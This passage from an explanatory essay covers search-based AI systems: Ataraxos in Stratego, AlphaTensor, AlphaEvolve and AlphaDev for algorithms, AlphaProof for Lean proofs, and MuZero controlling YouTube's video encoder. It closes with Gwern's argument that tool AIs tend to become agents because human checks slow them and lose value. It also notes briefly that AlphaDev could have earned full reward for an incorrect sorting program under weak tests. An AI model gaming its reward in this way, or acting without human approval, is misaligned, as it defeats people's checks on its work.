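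A third network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. The team trained it on completed self-play games, in which the true pieces are known. It predicts the pieces one at a time, using its earlier predictions, so if it has already placed the only marshal, it can avoid placing a second one. Ataraxos runs it repeatedly to get a set of plausible arrangements without listing all 10³³.

Ataraxos then chooses a move as follows:

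1. It samples arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. For each possible move, it continues the game from these arrangements, using its move network for both sides. In the match described below, it looked up to 40 moves ahead, counting both players' moves.
3. It averages the estimated outcomes at the ends of these continuations.
4. It raises the probabilities of moves with good averages and picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

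The last step makes only a limited change to the network's policy. If a smaller second penalty is ignored, each move's new probability is proportional to its old one times e^(value / 0.02). For example, if the network gives two moves 60 and 40 percent, and the search values the second 0.02 higher, the second move's probability rises to 64 percent. Always playing the highest-valued move would make Ataraxos predictable and make errors in the estimates more damaging.

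Sokota and colleagues measured the contribution of these parts:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Search, with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 |
| Search, with learned beliefs | 2218 |
| The same search, without the penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

Search with learned beliefs added 123 points, which means an expected score of about 67 percent against the network alone. The learned beliefs seem to account for more than half of this gain, although the error ranges for the two kinds of belief overlap slightly. Without the penalty, search made the program far weaker. The team attributes this to the search exploiting quirks of its own move network that other opponents do not share.

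Ataraxos needs exact rules for all of this. The team wrote a simulator that runs on graphics processors and handles about 10 million board updates per second while enforcing the complicated rules against endless chasing.

### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships, as many as anyone. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four, for a score of 85 percent. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. He also received extra money for wins and draws.

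This is strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than the best people, but weaker evidence that it has no serious gaps. Niemeijer had only 20 games, while the adversary that beat KataGo trained against copies of it over a very large number of games. At the 2025 world championship, where anyone attending could play, Ataraxos won 38 games and lost two.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in 2022. Sokota and colleagues object that most strong players had left the site and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including one to Niemeijer. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works.

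Ataraxos was also much cheaper to train than DeepNash. Its playing networks took a week on 16 H100 graphics processors and its belief network took four days on four H100s, which would cost less than $8,000 in total at 2025 prices. The Ataraxos team estimates that DeepNash's training would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, based partly on a DeepNash developer's memory of how long the run took. Ataraxos used about 163 million self-play games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

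The method also worked in other games. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, Ataraxos beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with three draws when it played without search, and by 31 to 14 with five draws when it used search. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, Ataraxos set new records with two to five players. Its average score rose with each additional player that used search.

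### What the programs model about an opponent

Ataraxos's belief network learns which pieces an opponent would probably have if that opponent played like Ataraxos. The search makes the same assumption about future moves. If Niemeijer habitually hid his flag in one corner, the program would not learn this from one game to the next. The team randomly disabled parts of the network during training to help it cope with unfamiliar play, but this does not adapt it to a particular person.

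Playing well does not require such a model. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. The disadvantage is that it does no better against an opponent who always plays rock.

The programs need some information about what the opponent knows about them, since a bluff works only if the opponent cannot rule it out. ReBeL includes this in its public belief state, which gives probabilities for both players' cards. Ataraxos receives a simpler version as part of its input. For each of its own pieces, the input gives the probability that an opponent would assign to every possible type, assuming that Ataraxos had arranged and moved its pieces at random. Ordinary code calculates these probabilities from the public record of the game.

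Both programs therefore represent the opponent's beliefs only as probabilities about cards or pieces. They do not represent anything outside the game, such as the opponent's tiredness or opinion of the program's developers. An engine's confined subject, the third reason for calling it a tool, here includes another player's knowledge, but only knowledge of the game.

Hidden information also weakens the second reason, exact rules, in a way that MuZero's learned model does not. A chess program searches from the real position, but in Stratego, Ataraxos searches from a board where its belief network has guessed the opponent's hidden pieces. Every move in the search is legal on that board, but the piece guessed to be the marshal may really be a bomb. Exact rules cannot correct this error, because it comes from the belief network.

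Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that the work appeared in *Nature* that September and suggests uses in business negotiations and cybersecurity. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to decisions for which people can build a fast, accurate simulator. Nobody has an exact simulator of a business negotiation, and a learned one would make the same kind of errors as MuZero in unfamiliar situations, in addition to the errors in the beliefs about hidden information.

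## Matrix multiplication and sorting recast as games

Many problems in mathematics and programming have exact rules, unlike a negotiation. AlphaZero's search can work on such a problem if people describe it as a game. They must define a state (the equivalent of a chess position), a set of moves with an exact result for each, and a score that a computer can calculate. The game doesn't need an opponent. DeepMind used this approach to look for faster ways to multiply matrices and sort numbers, and later to look for mathematical proofs.

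### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two 2-by-2 matrices, A and B, the usual method combines each row of A with each column of B:

- c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁
- c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
- c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁
- c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂

This takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out in full. In the example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8):

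| Product | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 · (−2) = −2 |
| m₂ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | 3 · 8 = 24 |
| m₃ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | 7 · 5 = 35 |
| m₄ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂) (b₂₁ + b₂₂) | −2 · 15 = −30 |
| m₅ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂) (b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 · 13 = 65 |
| m₆ | a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 · 2 = 8 |
| m₇ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁) (b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 · 11 = 22 |

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries of the result:

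- c₁₁ = m₅ + m₄ − m₂ + m₆ = 19
- c₁₂ = m₂ + m₁ = 22
- c₂₁ = m₆ + m₃ = 43
- c₂₂ = m₅ + m₇ + m₁ − m₃ = 50

The usual method gives the same four numbers. In c₁₂, for instance, m₂ contributes an unwanted a₁₁b₂₂, and m₁ cancels it.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, which is not worthwhile when the matrix entries are single numbers. But the formulas also work when each entry is a matrix, and multiplying two large matrices takes far longer than adding them. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the usual method needs a billion multiplications, while adding them takes a million additions.

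A program can multiply two 4-by-4 matrices by dividing each into four 2-by-2 blocks, applying Strassen's formulas to the blocks, and applying them again within each of the seven block products. This takes 7 · 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, ten levels of recursion reduce the count from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

### AlphaTensor's game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such formulas into a single-player game. Its program, AlphaTensor, is a version of AlphaZero.

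The state is a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor. For 2-by-2 matrices it has 4 · 4 · 4 = 64 cells, one for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result, C. At the start, a cell contains 1 if the product of its entries of A and B is one of the terms added to get its entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight cells contain 1, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

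A move consists of three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The program subtracts uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ from each cell (i, j, k). Each move stands for one multiplication in the finished method. The list u defines a combination of A's entries, v defines a combination of B's, and w determines where in C their product goes.

Strassen's m₁ multiplies a₁₁ by b₁₂ − b₂₂ and goes into c₁₂ and c₂₂. As a move, it is u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1), and it changes four cells:

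| Cell | Before | Subtracted | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₁₁, b₁₂, c₂₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₂ | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| a₁₁, b₂₂, c₂₂ | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The game ends when every cell is 0. The moves then add up to the original table, so the multiplications they stand for produce the correct C for any A and B. The program loses one point per move, so the usual method scores −8 and Strassen's −7. If it runs out of moves first, it also loses points for what remains in the table.

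A player who always chose the move that left the fewest non-zero cells would never find Strassen's method. The usual method removes a 1 with every move, so its first move leaves seven non-zero cells, whereas starting with Strassen's move for m₁ leaves ten. AlphaTensor's value network learns to estimate how many more moves a table needs, which is hard to judge by looking at the table.

AlphaTensor uses AlphaZero's search with several changes. In the 4-by-4 game modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, a move is a choice of 48 numbers, so there are about 280 trillion possible moves. AlphaTensor therefore samples moves from its policy network, as Sampled MuZero does. It also uses an optimistic estimate of a table's value instead of the average, because in a game with no opponent and no chance, a table is as good as the best sequence of moves from it.

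Random play would almost never solve the larger tables, so Fawzi and colleagues gave the network examples to imitate. Finding the moves that clear a given table is very hard, but it is easy to make a table with a known solution by choosing moves at random and adding up their terms. They made five million tables this way. Training on both these tables and AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone, even though random tables have different properties from those for matrix multiplication.

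The team also rewrote each problem in up to 100,000 different coordinate systems. The resulting tables have different entries but need the same minimum number of moves. AlphaTensor only had to solve one version, because it can convert that solution back into a solution of the original.

### What AlphaTensor found

After about a week of training, AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in this setting. In this arithmetic 1 + 1 = 0, so a cell whose terms add up to 2 instead of 0 counts as correct. In ordinary arithmetic that cell would be wrong, so the method doesn't carry over.

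In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched the previous best of 49 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices, though it found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to do so. It improved on the best known methods for some other sizes, cutting the multiplications for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 one from 80 to 76. By combining its methods for small matrices, Fawzi and colleagues improved the records for more than 70 sizes up to 12 by 12.

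AlphaTensor found ways to multiply small skew-symmetric matrices (in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal) by a list of numbers. The researchers noticed a pattern in these solutions, extended it to every size n and proved that it works. The resulting method takes (n − 1)(n + 2) / 2 multiplications, about half as many as earlier methods for large n.

Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program, so the team also trained AlphaTensor with running time as part of the score. At the end of a successful game, a real chip multiplied two matrices with 8,192 rows by the new method, and AlphaTensor lost points for the time this took. The resulting methods were faster than two rounds of Strassen's method on both a graphics processor and one of Google's TPUs. They used as many multiplications as Strassen's and more additions, but the compiler could merge those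 additions into fewer operations. The methods tuned to one chip did less well on the other.

Communications of the ACM called AlphaTensor's results "more theoretical than practical at this point". That seems fair for the record multiplication counts, but the timed methods brought a narrow practical gain.

### The record for 4-by-4 matrices

Other methods soon overtook some of AlphaTensor's results. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer lowered the count for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from AlphaTensor's 96 to 95. Their search uses no neural network. It starts from a complete method and looks for two terms that share a factor, which it can rewrite without changing their sum:

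u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w)

In AlphaTensor's moves, ⊗ means multiplying lists. A program changes terms at random until two can merge into one, which saves a multiplication. By 2025 mathematicians had a method for multiplying 5-by-5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with 93 multiplications, where AlphaTensor had needed 98.

The next step for 4-by-4 matrices came from another DeepMind program, AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a procedure very different from AlphaZero's:

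1. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve selects earlier programs from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a request to a language model, a network trained to write text and code.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluation function scores the changed program, and promising ones go into the database.

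*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation. The loop has no tree of moves and no value network trained by self-play. For matrix multiplication, the database held optimisation programs rather than methods of multiplying matrices. These programs adjusted the numbers in u, v and w little by little until the terms added up to the right table. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve redesigned much of this optimisation procedure through a series of 15 changes.

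The resulting program found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all. Dumas and colleagues note that someone had announced a similar 48-multiplication result earlier.

AlphaEvolve's formulas used the square root of −1, and so required complex numbers. This made the method unattractive for matrices of ordinary numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers in the usual way takes four ordinary multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that left only ordinary fractions in the formulas. If V is an invertible matrix, then AB = (AV)(V⁻¹B), so V can alter the coefficients without adding a multiplication.

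| Year | Found by | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's method, used twice | 49 | All of these arithmetics |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Modulo 2 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | 48 | Wherever division by 2 is possible |

In late 2026, the record was still 48 multiplications for both complex and ordinary numbers. In *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, the research group Epoch AI lists finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem, and thinks 48 is probably not the minimum.

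For very large matrices, the progress of 2026 came from elsewhere. The goal there is to lower the exponent of n, the number of rows, in the count of operations. The usual method needs about n³ operations and Strassen's about n^2.81, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. The argument did not produce an algorithm, but Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) and Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) each supplied one. In November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

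This does not change the 4-by-4 record of 48 multiplications. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the proof also shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4) / 2 multiplications. For n = 4, that minimum is 12 after rounding up, far below 48. Maier also expects no change to practical computing.

### Sorting as a game of adding instructions

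Programs usually sort a long list by splitting it into shorter ones, so they spend part of their time sorting just a few numbers. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) used AlphaDev, another version of AlphaZero, to improve the code for these short sorts.

AlphaDev writes in assembly language, in which each line is a single instruction to the processor, such as "copy this number" or "compare these two". The state consists of the program so far and the contents of the processor's storage after running it on a set of test inputs. A move adds one instruction. The reward depends on how many numbers end up in the right place and on how fast the program is, measured by either its length or its running time. AlphaDev has separate value estimates for correctness and speed.

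AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers, A, B and C, in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version. The standard approach first puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C, and later calculates the smallest of all three. Since B ≤ C, the smallest is the smaller of A and B, so the program can leave out one instruction that copies a number. AlphaDev also reduced the count for five numbers from 46 to 42, but found no saving for four.

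The developers of LLVM's libc++, a widely used version of the standard library for the programming language C++, adopted code based on AlphaDev's programs. Google DeepMind (2023) described this as the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The gain depends heavily on the length of the list:

| Length of list | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
| 5 numbers | Up to 70% |
| More than 250,000 numbers | About 1.7% |

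The second figure is small because a program sorting a long list spends most of its time splitting the list up, and AlphaDev did not change that step.

Critics questioned whether the discovery was new and whether the gain was large. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave the language model GPT-4 the human-written code for sorting three numbers, and it suggested removing the same instruction AlphaDev had removed. The programmer Cassio Neri published a version that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's. The 70 percent figure also includes the effect of avoiding branches, points at which the processor has to guess which instruction comes next. The new library code avoids them, but programmers already knew that avoiding branches speeds up short sorts.

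These objections weaken the case that sorting needed AlphaZero's method, but the new code is still useful, because a gain of 1.7 percent is worthwhile in a library that so many programs use. DeepMind says that algorithms for sorting, hashing and matrix multiplication found by versions of AlphaZero now run trillions of times a day. That is plausible for sorting, since the code is in a standard library. For matrix multiplication, Fawzi and colleagues reported speed tests but no such use.

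### Proofs as a game

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, applies the method to mathematical proofs. It writes them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The state is a list of what is known and what remains to be shown. A move is a proof step, and Lean either rejects it or returns the new state. The program wins when nothing remains to be shown, and a penalty for each step favours short proofs.

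A proof that the square of an even number is even might go like this:

| Move | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|
| Start, with n even | n² is even |
| Write n as 2k | (2k)² is even |
| Propose 2k² as half of it | (2k)² = 2 · 2k² |
| Multiply out both sides | Nothing |

Proposing 2k² is the hard move because that expression does not appear in the problem. AlphaZero can list every legal move in chess, but here the possible suggestions are unlimited, so a language model proposes them.

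AlphaProof learned from millions of mathematical problems that a language model had translated into Lean. A faulty translation did little harm, because AlphaProof could usually still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, it solved three of the six problems, and another DeepMind program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated these problems into Lean. The programs took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

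Machines have since produced much longer Lean proofs. OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 has 592 files, not counting Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics it builds on.

### What a check covers

People cannot read the evaluations of the networks in AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof, but they can check the results without knowing anything about those networks. For 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaTensor's table has 4,096 cells, and a laptop can add up the terms of a proposed method and compare the total with the original table almost at once. Epoch AI specifies such a test for its unsolved problem and requires coefficients to be exact fractions or algebraic numbers, because rounded decimals could hide a small error.

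Most chess and Go positions allow no such check. KataGo put its winning chances above 99 percent in games that it was losing, and its users had no quick way to find the mistake. If AlphaTensor's value network makes a similar error, the program may miss a short method or waste time on a bad line. But a wrong method cannot pass the check, because at least one cell of the table would not match. The readable evaluation, one of the five reasons for calling a classical engine a tool, therefore matters much less here.

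Sorting programs are easy to check for a different reason. A program that only compares and copies numbers treats 3, 1, 2 the same way as 300, 100, 200, so only the order of the inputs matters. Three numbers can come in 13 different orders, counting ties, and a program that correctly sorts one example of each will correctly sort any three numbers. With fewer tests, AlphaDev could have earned a full reward for a program that failed on the untested orders.

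A successful check shows that 48 multiplications are enough, but it doesn't show that 47 are too few or that the method is fast. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) also count the other operations. Their best direct version of the 48-multiplication method needs 204 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants, compared with 156 for the 49-multiplication method based on Strassen's algorithm. For a single pair of 4-by-4 matrices, the record method therefore needs more operations in total, 252 compared with 205.

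The saving grows as a program applies the method to blocks within blocks. On these counts, the 48-multiplication method overtakes the 49-multiplication one only when the matrices have about 24 million rows, and storing one such matrix would take more than four petabytes. Other versions convert the matrices into a different form first, and the best of these overtakes at about 4,500 rows, not counting the conversion. The GitHub user Phialsbasement confirmed in *AlphaEvolveVerify* that AlphaEvolve's method gives correct results, but their implementation of it ran slower than their implementation of Strassen's. Such timings depend on the code and the chip, as AlphaTensor's tests on two processors also showed.

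An exact check also doesn't cover rounding error. Computers usually store numbers to a limited number of digits, so formulas that are equal on paper can accumulate different errors in practice. Mathematicians have therefore continued to rearrange the 48 multiplications. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version with smaller errors, though Dumas and colleagues count more operations in it than in their fastest version.

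In Lean, the main gap is between the statement people care about and the one the computer checked. The written version of OpenAI's theorem covers methods that use division, but Maier points out that the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. This makes little difference to the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't help over infinite fields such as the ordinary fractions. But readers have to know that themselves, because Lean cannot detect that a statement is narrower than intended.

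The proof itself can be checked without such judgement. In December 2026 Go Check Yourself, a website that audits mathematical results, reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* that it had rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof and run it successfully through two separately written checkers. OpenAI's unformalised work has been less reliable. According to Maier, the company withdrew three manuscripts in October that it had not put into Lean, after someone found a sign error.

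All of this depends on a check that a computer can run by itself. Novikov and colleagues call this requirement AlphaEvolve's main limitation, because it rules out problems where people would have to test each proposal with an experiment by hand.

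## Video compression: a learned controller in service

Video compression also has a score that a computer can calculate by itself, based on how much data the compressed video takes up and how much its pictures differ from the originals. DeepMind used these measurements to train a version of MuZero that makes one of the decisions of the encoder, the program that compresses the video. YouTube was using this version by early 2022. Its choices take effect without anyone reviewing them, whereas a chess player can ignore an engine's suggestion.

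### Rate control

VP9 is a video format that YouTube uses widely, and libvpx is an open-source encoder for it. The encoder predicts most pictures, or frames, from others and stores the differences, which it rounds to save space. The quantisation parameter (QP), a number from 0 to 255, sets how coarse the rounding is. A lower QP gives a more accurate picture but takes more bits.

Rate control means choosing a QP for each frame so that the video looks as good as possible without exceeding a target size. Suppose that a video has three frames and a limit of 100 kilobits, and that each frame has only two settings (the numbers are invented):

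| Frame | Stored finely | Stored coarsely |
|---|---|---|
| 1, calm | 40 kilobits, error 4 | 20 kilobits, error 10 |
| 2, calm | 40 kilobits, error 4 | 20 kilobits, error 10 |
| 3, busy | 60 kilobits, error 20 | 20 kilobits, error 100 |

If the encoder stores the two calm frames finely, it has 20 kilobits left and must store the busy one coarsely, for a total error of 108. If it stores the calm frames coarsely, it has enough bits left to store the busy one finely, and the total error is 40.

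Early choices also matter because later frames copy from earlier ones. If storing frame 1 finely saves 10 kilobits on each of the other two, the encoder can store frame 1 finely, frame 2 coarsely and frame 3 finely for 40 + 10 + 50 = 100 kilobits. The error then falls to 34.

A five-second clip at 30 frames per second has 150 frames, and choosing one of 256 settings for each frame gives more than 10³⁶⁰ combinations. No simple equation links the settings to the size and quality of the compressed video, so programmers have relied on handwritten rules of thumb.

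### MuZero inside the encoder

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) replaced these rules with a learned controller and left the rest of libvpx as it was. The encoder still goes through the video twice. On the first pass it collects statistics about every frame, such as how much motion it contains and how well other frames predict it. On the second pass it compresses the frames one by one, and the controller chooses a QP before each frame is compressed.

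The controller receives:

- the first-pass statistics for the whole video, which show whether a busy scene is coming
- the QP, size and quality of each frame compressed so far
- the position and type of the next frame
- the video's length, the target bitrate (the number of bits per second) and the share of the budget already spent

In training, the program searches with a learned model, as the original MuZero does. It could instead use the encoder itself as an exact simulator, but a search with 200 simulations per frame would then have to compress about 200 frames to choose one setting.

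Mandhane and colleagues also trained the network to predict the size and quality of the last compressed frame and of the finished video. They found these extra predictions crucial for learning how the encoder behaves. MuZero is not trained to make similar extra predictions for board games. The predictions make part of this model readable, because people can compare them with the encoder's output.

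The tree search ran only during training. In the tests, the controller used the QP with the highest probability under the policy network, because rate control has to be fast. If YouTube uses it the same way, there is no search tree to inspect and no simulation count to limit.

### Competing with its own record

The training needed a single score for two goals, high quality and a size within the limit. The team measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 · log₁₀(255² / error) decibels. The error is the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixels. If the errors in the three-frame example are measured this way, the best choice has an average error of 11.3 and a PSNR of 37.6 decibels.

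If the score is the PSNR minus a fixed penalty for each kilobit per second over the target, no single penalty suits every video. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 decibels, and exceeding the target by 50 kilobits per second would improve one video by 0.2 decibels and another by 1. The total penalty is 0.5 decibels for both, so overshooting lowers the first video's score and raises the second's. With a much higher penalty, even a small risk of overshooting outweighs any gain in quality, and the program scores best by staying well below the target.

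Mandhane and colleagues instead compared each attempt with the program's own record. For every combination of training video and target, they stored a running average of the PSNR and of the overshoot, which is negative when the video is below the target. The program gets +1 or −1 after each attempt:

1. If the new attempt or the record exceeds the target, the program wins if its overshoot is no larger than the record's.
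2. If both are within the target, the program wins if its PSNR is at least as high as the record's.

Some invented attempts show how this works:

| Record | New attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 36.0 decibels, 10 over | 35.5 decibels, 4 over | +1 |
| 36.0 decibels, 10 over | 37.0 decibels, 20 over | −1 |
| 36.0 decibels, 5 under | 36.2 decibels, 2 under | +1 |
| 36.0 decibels, 5 under | 38.0 decibels, 3 over | −1 |
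| 36.0 decibels, 5 under | 35.9 decibels, 30 under | −1 |

The size limit always takes priority over quality, so nobody has to choose how many decibels of quality justify an extra kilobit. The record rises as the program improves, which keeps the task challenging. In the published pseudocode, the latest attempt makes up 90 percent of the new average, so the program is mostly measured against its previous attempt. The method requires extra training because the program must compress each video several times at each target before the record is a useful standard.

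The last attempt in the table saves 25 kilobits per second for a barely visible loss of quality, but it counts as a defeat. The team therefore trained a second version that compares PSNR − 0.005 · overshoot instead of PSNR alone. By this measure, the same attempt scores 36.05 against the record's 36.025 and wins. The new measure brings back a hand-chosen weight, but only for videos within the limit, and small changes to the weight made little difference.

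### What it saved

The team trained the controller on 20,000 short videos. They then tested it on 3,062 five-second clips from a YouTube collection, with nine target bitrates for each, against libvpx's standard two-pass controller. To compare data use at equal quality, they plotted quality against bitrate for each controller and averaged the gap between the curves. They did this for PSNR and also for VMAF, a measure designed to match what viewers perceive:

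| Controller | Data at equal PSNR | Data at equal VMAF | Over target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | baseline | baseline | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| MuZero | −4.7% | −0.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
| MuZero, second version | −6.3% | −1.9% | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% |
| MuZero trained on a weighted sum | +256% | +195% | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% |

The last three columns give the share of tests. The version trained on a weighted sum was more than 5 percent below the target in about 74 percent of tests and more than 5 percent above it in most of the others. The team had found the weighted sum hard to tune, so a better-tuned one might do less badly.

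The learned controller clearly kept to the limit better than libvpx, but the size of the saving depends on the quality measure. The headline figure of 6.3 percent uses the measure the program was trained on. By VMAF, the saving is less than a third of that.

Some of the gains came from planning ahead, as in the three-frame example. In one clip, the scene changed just before the end, when libvpx had nearly used up its bit budget and had to encode the last frames at low quality. The learned controller had saved bits over the first 140 frames and could encode the last ones reasonably well.

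DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4 percent on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic". DeepMind didn't explain in the announcement how it measured quality on that traffic. In *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, Kahn (2022) quoted a DeepMind researcher as saying the system was in use on most, but not all, YouTube videos.

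Kahn also described a fault with slideshows. Viewers care about the slides, but the controller often gave more bits to the brief transitions between them. Chenjie Gu, one of the researchers, explained that the program doesn't understand how people experience video. YouTube's engineers fixed the problem with handwritten rules for slideshows. This was much easier than repairing KataGo's evaluation of rings of stones, presumably because a slideshow is easy to recognise and no opponent was looking for variations. The fault also shows that an automatic score can be based on exact measurements of a video's size and PSNR and still miss what viewers notice.

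### Whether YouTube still uses it

The latest dated confirmation that MuZero was in use at YouTube appears to be Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023). It reports that MuZero was now also helping to decide how to group frames and which frames others should copy from, which brought further savings. An undated DeepMind page still describes MuZero's work on YouTube in the present tense, while another, *YouTube*, gives the 4 percent figure only as the result "at launch".

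The encoder's code provides indirect evidence. Debian's *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, from libvpx 1.16.0, still lets an outside program set each frame's QP and choose how frames are grouped. According to release notes on Searchfox (2026), an encoder for AV1, the successor to VP9, gained a similar but experimental option in May 2026. Neither file mentions MuZero.

The controller may matter less than it did, even if it is still running. The Russian news report *YouTube добавит поддержку AV2 в начале 2027 года, Intel готовит SVT-AV2* (OpenNET, 2026) states that 90 percent of YouTube's content was available in AV1 by March 2026. *YouTube streams may look better and buffer less* (McNeal, 2026) reports that YouTube plans to introduce the next format, AV2, in early 2027, and that it should be 25 to 32 percent more efficient than AV1. A change of format can therefore save several times as much as the learned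 controller did.

Research on the method has continued with *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to rate control in encoders that use neural networks for the compression itself.

### Decisions that nobody approves

The fourth reason for calling a chess engine a tool is that its output is advisory. The rate controller doesn't advise any person; it returns a QP, which the encoder uses immediately. In Karnofsky's terms, the system as a whole calculates an action and then carries it out, as an agent does.

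But nobody approved the settings chosen by libvpx's handwritten controller either. Approval would have been impractical, since a person who took one second per frame would need two and a half minutes for a five-second clip. Rate control was already automatic before MuZero, and it resembles Yudkowsky's example of cars that adjust their own fuel mixture.

Karnofsky's two steps also remain separate. Engineers could run the learned controller, record its choices and let the handwritten one set the QP. In the libvpx interface, an outside controller can return −1, a reserved value that leaves the decision to the encoder. People still choose the target bitrate and which controller to install, and they can add rules, as they did for slideshows.

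Engineers have to rely mostly on tests when they accept the learned controller, whereas they could read the rule behind every future decision of a handwritten one, even if its results might still surprise them. According to Kahn, the learned controller often ignored a standard rule that the first frame in a scene and a reference frame about ten frames later should both get as many bits as possible. Giving that many to only one of them was often enough. As with Stockfish's network, tests can miss errors on unusual inputs, and here nobody checks the outputs one by one.

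### Gwern's argument

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the people who build and use tool AIs will tend to turn them into agents.

Part of the argument is economic. If a person's checks take up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. The checks also lose value as programs improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, the human players at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Users also usually want a result, such as reaching a destination, rather than advice, such as directions.

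Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a program that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman only after it moved from predicting human moves to playing against itself. An agent can also refrain from acting, so in principle it can do anything a tool can, though Gwern adds that it needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. "Acting" here includes choosing training examples and deciding how long to compute. A program can act in this sense throughout its training and still only give advice afterwards, as AlphaZero does.

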